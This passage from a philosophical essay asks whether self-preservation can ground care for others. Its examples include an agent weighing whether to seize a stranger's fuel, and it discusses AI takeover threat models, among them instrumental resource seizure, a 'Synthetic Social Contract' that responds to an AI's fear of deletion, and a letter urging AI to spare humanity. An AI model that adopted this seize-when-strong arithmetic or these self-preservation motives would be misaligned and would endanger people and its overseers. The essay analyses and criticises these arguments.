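The agent is indifferent to region *i* if *U*ᵢ, its utility from that region, stays the same whatever happens there. Suppose it can take resources from the region through actions that yield at least as many resources as they use, and that it could achieve more elsewhere with these resources than without them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that every optimal plan then interferes with the region, because leaving it alone gains the agent nothing there and means achieving less elsewhere.

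Caring about the region a little doesn't change this. Let Δ be the largest difference that the region's condition could make to the agent's total. She will still interfere whenever the region's resources would add more than Δ to her total if used elsewhere. If the stranger's fuel would add 10 to what she can achieve, and his survival is worth only 6 to her, she will take the fuel.

A region is not necessarily safe even if the agent cares about it a great deal. Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate this with a toy world in which each region is a row of 0s and 1s. The agent can burn any digit for one unit of energy, which permanently replaces it with a useless X, and can use one unit to turn a 0 into a 1. It wants as many 1s as possible, and cares about some regions more than others. Suppose the inhabitants of a region need the pattern 0110. If the agent is indifferent to their region and has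 enough 0s to improve elsewhere, it will burn all of their digits or all but one. If theirs is the only region and the agent cares about it, the agent will burn one 0 for the energy to change the other, leaving X111. The region is now better by the agent's standard, but the inhabitants have lost the pattern they needed. Similarly, an agent that valued only the stranger's heartbeat would have no objection to keeping him sedated for the rest of his life.

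Benson-Tilsen and Soares don't claim their theorems are difficult or surprising, and their model simplifies a great deal. Its agent knows the result of everything it could do. The agent also stands outside the universe it acts on, so they can represent its death only crudely, for example as some region entering a state after which the agent's actions have no effect. The model is therefore better at explaining why a powerful agent would take resources than why it would protect itself.

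Benson-Tilsen and Soares reject the physicist Frank Tipler's suggestion that powerful machines will leave people alone because resources are so abundant. They reply that an agent can take what is available elsewhere and what people have too. It will leave people alone only if what they have isn't worth the trouble of taking, which is hard to believe when sunlight alone brings about ten million joules a day to each square metre of land. An agent that values only its own survival is indifferent to every region except its own, so only the trouble of taking things can stop it.

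### When seizing pays better than trading

Some writers expect powerful agents to behave well because trade and cooperation are useful for almost any goal. Benson-Tilsen and Soares agree that both are useful, but in their model an agent trades only as long as it gains more by trading than by taking what it wants.

An example shows how this works. Suppose that seizing another person's supplies would add 100 days to the agent's life expectancy, that a failed attempt would take away 200, and that fighting costs her 5 days whether she wins or loses. Peaceful trade would add 40. If *p* is her chance of success, seizing is worth

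100*p* − 200(1 − *p*) − 5 = 300*p* − 205.

Seizing is worth more to her than trading, which is worth 40, only if *p* is greater than 245/300, or about 0.82. If the other person has nothing to trade, her alternative is to leave him alone, which is worth nothing to her, so the threshold falls to 205/300, or about 0.68.

| Chance of success | Value of seizing | If he can trade | If he has nothing to trade |
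|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −25 | Trade | Leave him alone |
| 0.7 | 5 | Trade | Seize |
| 0.9 | 65 | Seize | Seize |

An agent who trades at 0.7 and attacks at 0.9 is following the same rule in both cases. Her neighbour was safe under that rule only because he was strong enough. Anyone who has relied on her good behaviour therefore has reason to worry when she buys a weapon or when they fall ill themselves.

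The line for 0.7 describes the partner who is no longer useful. The agent does better to keep the stranger alive while he is mending the generator and to unplug him once he has mended it, although neither's strength has changed. If he foresees this, he will leave a fault that only he understands, or refuse to start. So the resource view can also be bad for the agent, since she may need help that nobody will give her on these terms. Gauthier's constrained maximiser, who keeps fair bargains even when she could gain by breaking them, would go on sharing the fuel, but the stranger has this protection only because he once had something to offer.

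When the agent is certain to succeed, seizing is worth 95 days, so a single trade worth 40 can't protect anyone, but a long series of trades might. If after each trade there is a chance *w* of another, trading is worth 40/(1 − *w*) days, which is more than 95 if *w* is above about 0.58. A sufficiently productive person can thus be safe even from someone who could kill him without risk. But an agent that strong could also threaten his cable and make him work for nothing, so his usefulness gives her a reason to keep him alive but not to keep him free.

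### Creatures too weak to resist

In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals*, Hume imagined rational creatures living among us who were so much weaker than us in body and mind that they could never "make us feel the effects of their resentment". He thought the laws of humanity would bind us to treat them gently, but we would have no duties of justice towards them, and they would have no property rights against us. He also thought that our dealings with them would not count as society, which requires some degree of equality, because we would simply command and they would obey.

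*Hume on Resentment* points out that these creatures are rational enough to obey orders, give up their possessions and resent their inferior status. They mind how we treat them as much as an equal would, and lack only the power to retaliate. Yet they neither take part in the conventions that create rights nor benefit from them.

Hume didn't hold the resource view, since he believed that people naturally feel for one another. His weak creatures can therefore still appeal to our humanity. An agent who cares only about surviving lacks that feeling, and once justice no longer applies, she has no other reason to be gentle. Hume also saw how unreliable the feeling can be. He remarked that Europeans' great superiority over the native peoples of America had tempted them to see those peoples as such creatures, and to abandon the restraints of both justice and humanity.

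### People and animals left out of the contract

Critics often say that a contract can't protect infants or animals because they can't make agreements. Eggers (2017), in *Applied ethics*, thinks this objection doesn't apply to modern contract theorists, who ask what rules self-interested individuals would agree to if they had the choice, not what anyone actually agreed to. We can ask this question on behalf of a being that can't speak.

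For Eggers, the real difficulty is explaining why anyone would want to include that being. He takes up three conditions for inclusion from the German philosopher Peter Stemmer (interests, reason and power) and argues that power almost entirely determines who is included. A being has power in this sense if it can do something that others want to prevent or secure. If it can't, the bargainers gain nothing by accepting limits on how they treat it. Contract theorists require reason mainly because a being that can't control its behaviour can't offer anything reliable in return.

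In *Morals by Agreement*, Gauthier accepted that a morality based on mutual benefit excludes animals, the unborn and people with severe congenital disabilities. He also held that nobody should come to a bargain with advantages gained by making the others worse off, a restriction he called the Lockean proviso. But he defended it by arguing that people won't willingly cooperate with someone who ignores it, so it doesn't protect those whose cooperation nobody needs.

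A contract theorist can try to include each excluded group. Infants will probably be useful when they grow up, which gives a community a good reason to care for them but gives no reason to an agent trying to survive the next ten days. Most disabled people cooperate with others like anyone else, so the difficulty concerns those whose disabilities prevent it. Equals have a selfish reason to insure one another against developing such a disability. But each of them already knows she wasn't born with one, so she has no selfish reason to extend the insurance to people who were.

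Later generations can do nothing to the people whose choices affect them. Generations do overlap, and the old need the young to look after them, so people have a reason to treat their immediate successors well. But this gives them no reason to worry about a buried tank of waste that will begin to leak in three hundred years.

Eggers makes the best case for including some animals. A horse behaves differently towards people who feed it and people who don't, and this gives its owner a reason to go on feeding it. He argues that we can think of the relationship as the result of a hypothetical agreement, even though the horse has no idea of a moral requirement. This extends the contract to creatures that can't reason. But once a horse is too lame to work, its owner loses that reason to feed it, and the horse is in the same position as the stranger who has finished mending the generator.

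Eggers traces the harshest conclusions to the narrow self-interest that Hobbes, Gauthier and Stemmer chose to start from. If the bargainers have wider interests, the results are more humane, since parents who love their children will insist on rules that protect them. This is a sensible defence of contract theories in general, but it can't support an ethics based on self-preservation, because an agent whose only interest is survival doesn't love anyone. Even among loving parents, an orphan is protected only if someone happens to care about him.

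Contract theories that aren't based on selfish bargaining face this difficulty too. The University of Maryland's *Contractualism on animals* explains why theories that look for rules nobody could reasonably reject also seem to give basic rights only to rational agents. The philosopher Norcross objects that all the well-known contract theories beg the question against animals. He makes this objection while discussing the argument from marginal cases, according to which some humans can reason no better than some animals, so whatever excludes the animals threatens to exclude those people as well. A contract theorist could reply that she derived the conclusion that animals don't count from what bargainers would accept, rather than assuming it. But someone who thinks it wrong to torture a dog can take that derivation as evidence that morality includes more than what bargainers would accept.

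### Prudent reasons to spare the weak

Even an agent who takes the resource view might be wise to leave weaker beings alone. Chakrabarti (2025) collected such reasons in a letter to future AI systems, asking them to spare humanity. The letter, which revises an earlier one by James Miller and others, is written mostly for a reader that neither loves nor hates people but could use their atoms. Most of its arguments would apply equally well to the agent in the building.

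*The agent may be weaker than she thinks.* Chakrabarti warns that the designers of an AI system may have hidden safeguards in it or may be testing it in a simulation, and that armies have often feigned confusion to draw an overconfident enemy into a reckless attack. Such doubts can prevent an attack, but they also give the agent a reason to investigate. Suppose she can gain 40 days of life by trading with a stranger, or try to seize what he has, with a chance of success that is equally likely to be 0.95 or 0.65. Her average chance is 0.8, which makes seizing worth 35 days, so she trades. If she could learn her actual chance first, she would seize for 80 days when it is 0.95 and trade for 40 when it is 0.65, for an average of 60. It is therefore worth up to 20 days of her life to investigate him.

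This protection is stronger when she has more to lose. If she would lose forty years by failing, instead of 200 days, she should prefer trade unless her chance of success is above 99.6 per cent. A long-lived agent could therefore be peaceful for a long time, but only until it is sure enough of success, and with the unconscious stranger it can be that sure from the start.

*Stronger agents may come later.* They might be other AI systems or visitors from elsewhere in the universe, and they might judge her by how she treated those who were weaker. If she is certain to succeed, seizing gains her 55 days more than a single trade, so a 0.4 per cent chance that a stronger agent would punish her by taking forty years of her life is enough to cancel that gain.

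But the same reasoning applies to a stronger agent that would kill her however she had treated others, unless she had gathered enough resources to defend herself. If she is as likely to meet this agent as the one that punishes cruelty, and has as much to lose, fear gives her no reason to spare anyone. Pascal's wager faces a similar objection, since there might be a god who punishes belief. She needs evidence that stronger agents are likely to reward restraint. Agents who take the resource view themselves won't, because they will care only about what she can do for them now. An agent that is confident of remaining the strongest has nobody to fear.

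Chakrabarti also suggests that an AI system might be safer from the systems it creates if it spared its own creators, because this would help establish a norm. That may work with creations that learn by imitation. But creations that understand its reasons will see that it spared its makers for its own safety, and they will spare it only while that is safer for them.

*Others may hear of it.* Chakrabarti argues that an agent that respects people's property and keeps their environment habitable shows future partners that it will cooperate. This protects people whose fate would become known to someone the agent needs. But those partners will be alarmed only if they think they could end up in the victim's place. Eighteenth-century slave traders could have excellent credit with one another, because their reputation for paying debts to equals didn't depend on how they treated people who couldn't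 demand payment. And nobody will ask what happened to the powerless stranger, so the agent loses no reputation by harming him.

*He may turn out to be useful.* Killing is irreversible, and an agent who expects to learn more has a reason to keep her options open. This is the most promising reason to spare the partner who has mended the generator. Suppose there is a 4 per cent chance that the truck will come after the fifth day but before the tenth, so that the agent will die if she shares the fuel and live if she doesn't, and a 6 per cent chance that the generator will fail again before the truck comes and only he could mend it. Ignoring the small chance that both happen, she is safer by two percentage points if she keeps him alive. But if he writes down instructions that let her mend it herself, she is safer without him.

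The value of keeping options open also tends to protect kinds of things rather than individuals. Chakrabarti mentions that humanity might be a useful source of data about biological societies, and that restoring it after destroying it would probably take a lot of resources. An agent could accept both points and still keep only a few thousand people in a reserve. If nobody ever found a use for them, the agent would have less reason each year to keep maintaining them.

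All these reasons can justify restraint, sometimes for a long time, but they depend on what the agent knows, whom she fears and what she might need. None of them implies that the stranger's death would be a wrong done to him.

### A contract between people and machines

In *Against Coercion*, Sekatskaya (2026) thinks that self-interest can do better if people and advanced AI systems change the terms on which they live together. She proposes a "Synthetic Social Contract" between them. In her view, an AI system's main reason for taking over would be that people can turn it off. The contract would remove that reason by making it a crime to delete such a system, and by giving it ownership of the computers it needs and of its weights, the numbers set in training that determine how it behaves. In return, the system would obey the law, pay taxes and be liable for harm it caused. Each side would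 give the other more freedom as trust grew.

Sekatskaya argues that the contract could hold even if the machines never came to share human values. A system that is already secure has less to gain from a takeover. It would also be less likely to succeed, because there would be many such systems, and the others would help people stop any that tried to dominate them all. Peace would be very valuable to the machines, because war would endanger the power stations, chip factories and supply chains that people run and the machines need. In the earlier calculation, the contract would therefore lower the gain from seizing and the chance of success, and raise the value of trade.

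This is a good argument as long as people and machines need each other, but a large gap in power would weaken each part of it. Sekatskaya concedes that an advanced system might eventually use robots to automate all its physical operations. Suppose that trade with people is worth 400 days to the system while they run its power stations. Seizing is then a mistake even if certain to succeed, because it gains only 95 days. When robots can run the power stations and trade is worth only 40 days, seizing is again the better choice if its chance of success is above 0.82.

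Legal security also depends on who enforces the law. If people have become too weak to delete the system, their promise not to do so adds little to its safety, and their courts can't make it keep its own promises. More resources would still help it with almost any goal, so it would have a reason to break the contract even if it no longer feared for its existence.

The rival systems offer more protection, since they could match a lawbreaker in speed and skill. They certainly have a reason to stop any one of them from dominating the rest. But that is a reason to keep the peace with one another, which they could also do by dividing up what people own. At the Berlin Conference of 1884–85, European governments, with no African government taking part, agreed on rules for claiming territory in Africa, partly to avoid conflict among themselves. The systems would defend people's share only if they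 gained more from the existing arrangement than from a division that left people out, which again depends on how useful people are.

Sekatskaya says that nothing can guarantee the contract would secure peace. She recommends it because she believes that permanent control of machines more intelligent than people is certain to fail. Even if she is right about that, her argument gives people a reason to make the contract early, while they still have something to bargain with, but it doesn't give the machines a lasting reason to keep it.

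The contract's protection of machines is equally conditional. Sekatskaya argues that people should accept the contract because it would prevent a takeover and make them richer. This argument gives them no reason to protect a machine that is too weak to threaten anyone and has no useful skills, however much it would lose by being deleted.

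## Can the self that is preserved include others?

A bargain protects the stranger only while he can help or harm the agent. He would be much safer if he were part of what she is trying to preserve. She pulls her hand out of a fire without asking what she will get in return, and the enlarged-self view gives her the same sort of reason to look after other people. Its defenders have to explain how others become part of the self she preserves, and whether strangers belong to it as well as friends.

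### The Stoic circles

The Stoics began with newborn animals. Cicero reports in *De Finibus* (45 BCE) that they thought a living creature feels attached to itself from birth. It has an impulse to preserve itself, likes whatever maintains its constitution (the way its body and mind are organised), and shrinks from whatever threatens to destroy it. Diogenes Laertius's *Vitae philosophorum* gives an argument for this from Chrysippus, who led the school in the third century BCE. Nature could have made an animal hostile to itself, indifferent to itself or fond of itself, and Chrysippus thought only the last was likely in something nature had taken care to make.

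The Greek word for this attachment is *oikeiōsis*, from *oikeios*, which describes what is one's own or belongs to one's household. *Stoic ethics* mentions doubts about whether the Stoics' ethics begins with this doctrine, but Cicero and Diogenes both put it at the start of their accounts.

Attachment to oneself doesn't yet include anyone else. Cicero's Stoics bring in other people through parents' love for their children. They argue that our bodies show that nature means us to have offspring, and that nature would be inconsistent if it wanted us to have offspring but didn't provide for them to be loved. Cicero says that human society grows from this love, and that the mere fact that someone is human should therefore keep other people from seeing him as alien.

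Hierocles, a Stoic of the second century CE, described how far the attachment can reach by placing each of us at the centre of a set of circles (translated in Sorabji 2024, *An Application of Social oikeiōsis (Affiliation) to Other Humans*). The smallest circle surrounds the mind and contains the body and whatever serves it. The next contains parents, siblings, wife and children, and the one after that uncles, aunts, grandparents, nephews, nieces and cousins. Then come the people of one's district, tribe and city, people from neighbouring cities, and people of the same race. The last circle contains the whole human race.

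Hierocles admits that goodwill declines as blood ties become more distant, and he tells his readers to make up for this by effort. They should keep pulling the circles inwards, treating people in each one as if they belonged to the next one in. He adds that it helps to call a cousin "brother" and an uncle "father".

### What justifies each step outwards?

Extending self-preservation from an agent's mind to her body is easy to justify, since she can't survive without her body. That reason doesn't cover her children, because a mother can survive without her child, often more easily. Cicero treats her love for the child as a second thing that nature has provided, rather than deriving it from her attachment to herself. Hamilton's rule explains why such love would evolve, but it doesn't make the child part of the mother.

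The steps towards strangers are even harder to justify. Hierocles's advice about names may well work, because people do become fonder of those they call "brother". But it would work just as well for a gang that calls its members brothers and preys on everyone else. Sorabji points out that both Hierocles and Cicero use words that mean "should" or "must" in these passages. They are telling people to widen their concern, so they need to give a reason as well as a method.

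The Stoics did have a reason to care about strangers, but it came from their view of the universe. Cicero reports Chrysippus's claim that other animals exist for the sake of human beings and gods, while human beings and gods exist for the sake of their own community. On this view, humans can use animals without injustice, but a bond of right connects each human being with all the others. If nature really had this purpose for us, and we ought to carry it out, we would have that reason too. But it wouldn't depend on anyone's wish to survive, and someone who doubts that nature has purposes can't use it.

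The Stoic speaker in Cicero's dialogue more or less accepts this. He says that we may come to value a friend more than the person who introduced us, and that in the same way we come to value wisdom more than the first impulses that led us to it. This is a plausible account of how people become moral, but it makes self-preservation the cause of moral concern and something else its ground.

*The Stoics and the Question of Familiarity (οἰκείωσις)* finds that Hierocles's circles of attachment, centred on the self, extend to humanity but keep the viewpoint of what is one's own. An anonymous ancient commentator on Plato's *Theaetetus* objected that attachment comes in degrees, so it can't support justice. He imagined a shipwreck in which only one of two wise people can be saved. However hard each has worked to draw the other closer, each remains at the centre of his own circles.

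Cicero's analogy between property and theatre seats is more useful for the shipwreck and the generator. A theatre is open to everyone, he says, but each person's seat is still his own, and the same can be true of property in a world that everyone shares. On this analogy, the stranger's half of the fuel is like his seat. That would give the agent a good reason to leave it alone, but the reason depends on their being separate people, because if he were part of her, his half would be hers too.

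### Spinoza's argument from striving

In the *Ethics* (1677), Benedict de Spinoza tried to derive concern for others from self-preservation without assuming that nature has purposes. He wrote the book in numbered propositions, like a geometry textbook, and scholars cite proposition 6 of part 3 as 3p6. The relevant steps are as follows.

1. Each thing strives, as far as it can by its own power, to persevere in its being (3p6). This striving, or *conatus*, is its actual essence (3p7).
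2. Reason demands nothing contrary to nature, so it demands that everyone seek his own advantage (the note to 4p18).
3. Virtue is power. The more a person succeeds in preserving his being, the more virtue he has (4p20). Nobody can want to live well without wanting to live (4p21), and no virtue comes before this striving (4p22).
4. Whatever agrees with our nature is good for us (4p31).
5. People always agree in nature only in so far as they live by reason (4p35), so nothing is more useful to a person than someone else who lives that way.
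6. The greatest good of such people is knowledge of God, which everyone can enjoy equally (4p36).
7. So whoever seeks virtue wants for others the good that he wants for himself (4p37).

"God" in this argument means nature as a whole, so the greatest good is to understand the world.

Spinoza bases the first step on the claim that only an external cause can destroy a thing. Candles and time bombs seem to be counterexamples, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Spinoza’s Psychological Theory* (2001) suggests that he might deny they are genuine individuals. It also points out a gap in the argument: a thing that doesn't strive to destroy itself might strive for something other than its own survival. Spinoza would reply that particular things express God's power, so each must be active, but this doesn't show that its activity must aim at its own survival.

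In *Theory of Conatus*, Viljanen argues that things strive not only to prolong their existence but also to produce the effects that follow from their own natures, which for a mind means understanding. This reading makes the later steps of the argument more plausible, since a mind that strives to understand has a reason to value knowledge. But it also moves the argument away from survival, since an agent that lives five days could learn more than one that lives ten.

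The second step has a different problem. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Benedict De Spinoza* takes "contrary to nature" to mean "impossible". On this reading, reason can't demand the impossible, and nobody can fail to seek his own advantage. But then there is no point in demanding that people seek it. Spinoza also says in 4p20 that people sometimes neglect their own advantage, and elsewhere he describes a greedy man who thinks of nothing but money. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that, for Spinoza, most people consciously seek to preserve themselves most of the time, and that they do so as far as they are rational. This makes better sense of the demand, but then we can't derive the demand from what people inevitably do.

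### Rivals who share a nature

The last four steps contain two arguments for caring about others. One is that rational people are useful to each other. They make good teachers and reliable allies. In the note to 4p18, Spinoza says that two individuals with the same nature who join together form one that is twice as powerful. He wanted people to agree so closely that they formed, as it were, a single mind and body. This comes close to an enlarged self, but the reason to join is the power each member gains, and the partner who has finished mending the generator would add very little.

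The other argument is that people with the same nature have the same good. If understanding is good for the agent because of what she is, it is good for a stranger too. That is true, but it doesn't make the stranger's understanding good for the agent. Two patients with the same rare blood type benefit from the same kind of blood, so they become rivals when the hospital has only one bag of it, while a patient with a different blood type would be no threat to either of them.

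Spinoza discusses a case like this in the note to 4p34. Peter has something that Paul loves, and Paul hates him for it. Spinoza argues that they quarrel because they differ, in that Peter thinks of the thing as his and Paul thinks of it as lost. Their shared love of it isn't the cause, he says, since in that respect they agree. This may be a good account of envy, but even if the two occupants of the building felt no envy and agreed completely about what the fuel is worth, there still wouldn't be enough of it.

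His better reply is that the greatest good, understanding, isn't scarce. The stranger can understand a proof without making the agent understand it any less, and the agent may even understand it better after they discuss it. A rational person would therefore rather have wise neighbours than ignorant ones. But both of them need working ventilators to go on understanding anything, and the reply doesn't settle who gets such necessities when there aren't enough.

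Spinoza knew that people are rarely as rational as this. In the second note to 4p37, he says their passions set them against one another even though they need one another's help. His remedy is a social contract much like Hobbes's.

Spinoza is stricter about dishonesty than a contract theorist needs to be. In proposition 4p72 he says that a free person, someone who lives entirely by reason, always acts honestly. In the note he adds that such a person would not use treachery even to save his own life. If reason recommended treachery to him, it would recommend it to everyone, and people could then make agreements only in order to deceive. This argument forbids even undetectable betrayal. But it depends on whether a reason for one person must be a reason for everyone, and that question matters even if the stranger is not part of the agent.

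The argument also covers too few beings, since neither the unconscious stranger nor a baby is living by reason. Spinoza accepted that animals have minds, but he thought that their natures differ from ours and that we may "use them at our pleasure". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, following the scholar John Grey, doubts that Spinoza should have drawn this conclusion from his own principles. A horse resembles us in needing food and fearing pain, so its nature seems to agree partly with ours. But an argument from likeness can't show whether beings very unlike the agent deserve her respect.

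### A body or a pattern?

For Spinoza, other people matter because they resemble the agent and can join forces with her. Whether they could literally be parts of her depends on what she is. If she is one particular body, a stranger is outside her, no matter how much she cares about him.

The machine occupant makes this less obvious. Engineers might have copied its memory to a computer in another town, where the copy would start running if the batteries failed. If the machine identifies with its hardware, it will regard a power failure as death and fight for the fuel, but if it identifies with the pattern of information in its memory, it has much less to lose, because the pattern will continue somewhere else.

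Hendrycks (2026), in *Eigenism*, argues that the human self is also a pattern. Severe dementia can destroy a person's memories, habits and values while her body stays alive. Hendrycks also thinks the pattern extends beyond the body. A wife may be the only other person who remembers years of her husband's private life, and a child may carry on a parent's values.

These examples show that we care about more than the survival of our bodies, but not that a friend is part of the agent. A complete copy of the agent's memory could think her thoughts and carry out her plans, whereas a friend who remembers the same holiday remembers it from his own point of view, and he won't inherit her intention to finish her book when she dies. Hendrycks can reply that he means "practical identity", the roles, relationships and traits that make up who someone is. Losing a friend can certainly damage her practical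 identity, because it damages her life as his friend, but it doesn't follow that he was part of what survives when she survives.

*Superintelligence Alignment Proposal*, an essay posted on an online forum, makes the self much larger. It suggests that an AI system might notice that its hardware, software and tasks all change, and decide that its essence is simply to strive. The system would find the same striving in every living thing and might protect them all as itself. A commenter objected that recognising a feature of oneself in others has nothing to do with one's own identity. A right-handed person shares that trait with billions of others without being any of them.

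The proposal also takes away the agent's reason to preserve herself. If she survives wherever anything strives, she will survive as long as there are bacteria, so she needn't guard her own cable. A view that enlarges the self to include others must still make it matter whether the agent herself lives. Hendrycks tries to do this by including others to different degrees.

### How Eigenism weighs other people

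Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, calls his theory Eigenism, from the German *eigen*, meaning "own". Derek Parfit had argued that what matters in personal identity comes in degrees. Hendrycks concludes that self-interested concern should come in degrees as well. An agent should judge an outcome by adding up the wellbeing of every being, each weighted by its connectedness to the agent:

*S* = Σ *c*(*i*) × *w*(*i*).

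Here *w*(*i*) is how well being *i* is doing, and *c*(*i*) is its share of the agent's pattern. An egoist gives herself a weight of 1 and everyone else 0, and a utilitarian gives everyone the same weight. Hendrycks thinks the right weights lie in between.

He doesn't measure connectedness by simple resemblance, because the agent shares her language and general knowledge with millions of people. He uses the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit among people who produce something together. If we can split the pattern into independent pieces, the method reduces to a simple rule. Each piece counts according to how much information it contains, and all the beings who carry it divide the credit equally:

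*c*(*i*) = (1/*H*) × Σ *h*(*X*)/*n*(*X*).

The sum covers every piece *X* of the agent's pattern that being *i* also carries. *h*(*X*) is the size of *X*, *n*(*X*) is the number of beings who carry it, and *H* is the size of the whole pattern.

Suppose an agent's pattern has 10 units. She alone holds 5 of them, such as private memories. She shares 3 with one friend, and 1,000 beings, including both of them, share the other 2. The example and the calculations from it below aren't Hendrycks's, but the calculations use his formula.

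| | From the 5 private units | From the 3 shared with the friend | From the 2 common units | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent | 5 | 1.5 | 0.002 | 0.6502 |
| The friend | 0 | 1.5 | 0.002 | 0.1502 |
| Each of 998 strangers | 0 | 0 | 0.002 | 0.0002 |

To get each weight, we add up the row and divide by 10. The weights of all 1,000 beings sum to 1.

The formula has some attractive results. It explains why the agent cares more about her friend than about a stranger, and it counts the friend's wellbeing directly, whether or not it affects the agent's own. Hendrycks thinks it could also make AI systems safer. A system that shared a long private history with a particular person would have a reason to protect that person as part of itself, but a system that treated all its users alike would lose nothing of itself if it destroyed any of them.

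But the formula gives too much weight to details that other people don't know. If the agent and her friend published their letters, and all 998 strangers read and remembered everything in them, 1,000 people would carry the 3 units that the two friends had shared. The friend's weight would fall from 0.1502 to 0.0005, the same as any reader's. Hendrycks accepts the general point, and argues for privacy because connectedness fades once others share the history. That may be right about uniqueness, but it is wrong about friendship, because the friend is no less dear to her when strangers know what he wrote.

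### How little a stranger counts

In the example, the agent's weight is 3,251 times a stranger's. She therefore has reason to make a sacrifice for a stranger only if he gains more than 3,251 times what she loses. She should let him have a headache for 135 days rather than have the same headache herself for an hour.

Hendrycks's own estimates are much more extreme. He gives a typical person's own self a weight of 0.577, their spouse 0.093, an only child 0.085 and a best friend 0.020. A stranger from the same culture gets 7.5 × 10<sup>−12</sup> and a foreign stranger 6.3 × 10<sup>−13</sup>. All 7.8 billion foreign strangers together get 0.0049, compared with 0.0038 for the family dog. He says these figures are illustrative and rest partly on informed guesses, but even if the strangers' weights were a thousand times larger, each stranger would still count for almost nothing.

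He uses the example of a parent who can save either her own child or two strangers from a burning building. Most people would agree that she may save her child. But by his figures, the child counts about twelve times as much as all the strangers in the world combined. The formula explains why she may choose her child over two people, but it also wrongly favors her child over a whole city.

One of Hendrycks's replies is that a policy can affect billions of strangers at once, so their combined weight may justify a small sacrifice. This is true if they gain enough. By his figures, if all foreign strangers gained equally, each would have to gain more than about 118 times what the agent lost.

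He also says that we have stronger reasons not to harm strangers than to help them. Each of us benefits from a society that disapproves of cruelty, and from people who will maintain the institutions that might one day preserve or restore us. He adds that future societies may find out what we did and decide on that basis whether to preserve us. Like Chakrabarti's arguments for sparing the weak, these reasons are prudential and don't depend on the stranger being part of us.

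In an appendix, Hendrycks suggests giving extra weight to carriers who are hard to replace. One version uses the logarithm of wellbeing. If death means a wellbeing of zero, the logarithm falls to minus infinity, so no gain to people who are already well off could justify killing an irreplaceable person. This infinite weight would again produce ties between options. The appendix then switches to ln(*w* + 1) to handle wellbeing below zero. But ln(0 + 1) is 0, so death is now a finite loss and the protection is no longer absolute.

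The stranger would in any case get little extra weight. That weight depends on how much of what he shares with the agent would be hard to reconstruct. He shares with her only what hundreds of other people also have, so little of it would be hard to reconstruct.

### When a friend's death raises the total

Because the weights sum to 1, *S* is a weighted average of everyone's wellbeing. When a carrier dies, the others who hold the same pieces take over his share of the credit. If they are doing better than he was, the average goes up.

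Let the agent's wellbeing be 10, her friend's 6 and every stranger's 5. The total is

0.6502 × 10 + 0.1502 × 6 + 0.1996 × 5 ≈ 8.40.

If the friend dies and nothing else changes, the agent becomes the only holder of the 3 units they shared. Her weight rises to 0.8002, and the total becomes

0.8002 × 10 + 0.1998 × 5 ≈ 9.00.

His death has improved the outcome by her standard, even though his life was worth living and he had done nothing to her. If his cable came loose in the cellar, the total would give her a reason to leave it loose.

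Her grief could change this only if it lowered her own wellbeing by about 0.75. Hendrycks criticises egoists for holding that a child's suffering matters to a parent only if it affects the parent. Similarly, the friend's death counts against the outcome here only because it makes the agent sad.

Hendrycks uses the same arithmetic to avoid the "Repugnant Conclusion" in population ethics, which says that an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living would be better than a smaller, flourishing one. He proves that adding people who are worse off than a community's members lowers the community's total for the commonly shared part of the pattern, because the newcomers take over credit that had belonged to people with better lives. He presents this as an advantage of the theory, but it also implies that removing people with worse lives would raise that total.

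He makes a similar point about copies. If a library had the last thousand copies of *Hamlet*, shredding 999 of them would leave the play intact. That seems right about books, but in the example the friend is a spare copy of what he shares with the agent, so she can lose him without losing any of it.

### Does adding up over time help?

Hendrycks's full formula adds up *S* over all future moments, and he argues that this protects people who are hard to replace. When such a person dies, part of the pattern may have no other carrier later on, so a sensible agent will keep that person safe.

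This does help the friend if he is likely to outlive the agent, because after she dies only he will remember what they shared. With the same figures, and ignoring any fading of the pattern, the yearly total after her death is about 2.80 if he is alive and 1.00 if he isn't. Each year he lives during her lifetime lowers the sum by 0.6, and each year he lives after her death raises it by 1.8. If she has thirty years left, he has to outlive her by about ten years for his survival to raise the sum. Hendrycks expects connectedness to fade with time, which would make the later years count for less and the required period longer.

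A friend who is likely to die before her gets no such protection, so an elderly friend is less protected than a young one. In the building, she has more reason to keep her friend alive because she might die this week, but only as a backup. If she told their whole history to someone younger and more cheerful, she would no longer need him as a backup.

Adding up over time helps a stranger even less. Hundreds of others have everything that he shares with the agent, so no part of her pattern ever depends on him. Even if he is unusually happy, with a wellbeing of 9, and would live for another forty years, losing him would reduce the sum by only about 0.03. A year of the agent's own life is worth about 5.6, so his forty years are worth roughly two days of hers. Under the formula, she should unplug him if doing so would certainly give her five more days.

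Some of these results come from dividing credit so that the weights sum to 1, and Hendrycks says that other measures of connectedness might be better. If each person's weight depended only on what he carried, nobody would gain weight when a friend died. But knowledge would then no longer count for less when many people had it, and Hendrycks would need another answer to the Repugnant Conclusion. The stranger might still count for very little, because weights based on similarity will always be small for someone who has little in common with the agent.

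### Other people as parts of me

A defender could assign better weights to other people, or follow Hierocles and keep drawing the circles of concern inward until a stranger counted for almost as much as the agent. The defender would still have to explain why the stranger counted.

It isn't quite fair to call an agent selfish for valuing others as parts of herself. Hendrycks can compare connectedness to a father's relation to his daughter, which doesn't stop him from acting for her sake. The agent cares about how well her friend is doing, and their shared pattern only explains why she cares so much. This makes her concern less instrumental than that of an agent in some experiments, whose internal state engineers have coupled to someone else's. That agent might feed the other only to relieve its own hunger.

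But the father still loves his daughter if an accident destroys her memory of him. Under Hendrycks's formula, a friend who develops dementia and forgets everything he shared with the agent drops from a weight of 0.1502 to 0.0002 or less, which makes him a stranger to her when he most needs a friend. If she visited him anyway and the visits made her tired and unhappy, the formula implies that she would be mistaken about her own interests.

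The view also misdescribes what she does to a stranger when she unplugs him. She takes his life, which would be just as serious a wrong if he had nothing in common with her. If the objection to killing him is that she would lose a small part of herself, then the complaint is hers, and she can waive it.

Hierocles, in *On Fraternal Love*, describes brothers as parts of one another, like the eyes and hands of a single body. He meant that they should help each other, as hands do. But people also sacrifice parts of their bodies to benefit the whole. If the agent's finger is infected and threatens her life, a surgeon needs only her consent to remove it. If the stranger were part of her in the same way, her consent alone would be enough to unplug him.

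## Do agents made to maintain themselves come to help others?

Most people flinch when they see someone else get hurt, whether or not they think of that person as part of themselves. If every agent that has to maintain its own body came to react this way, self-preservation could lead to concern for others without any argument. Researchers have started to test this idea on artificial agents.

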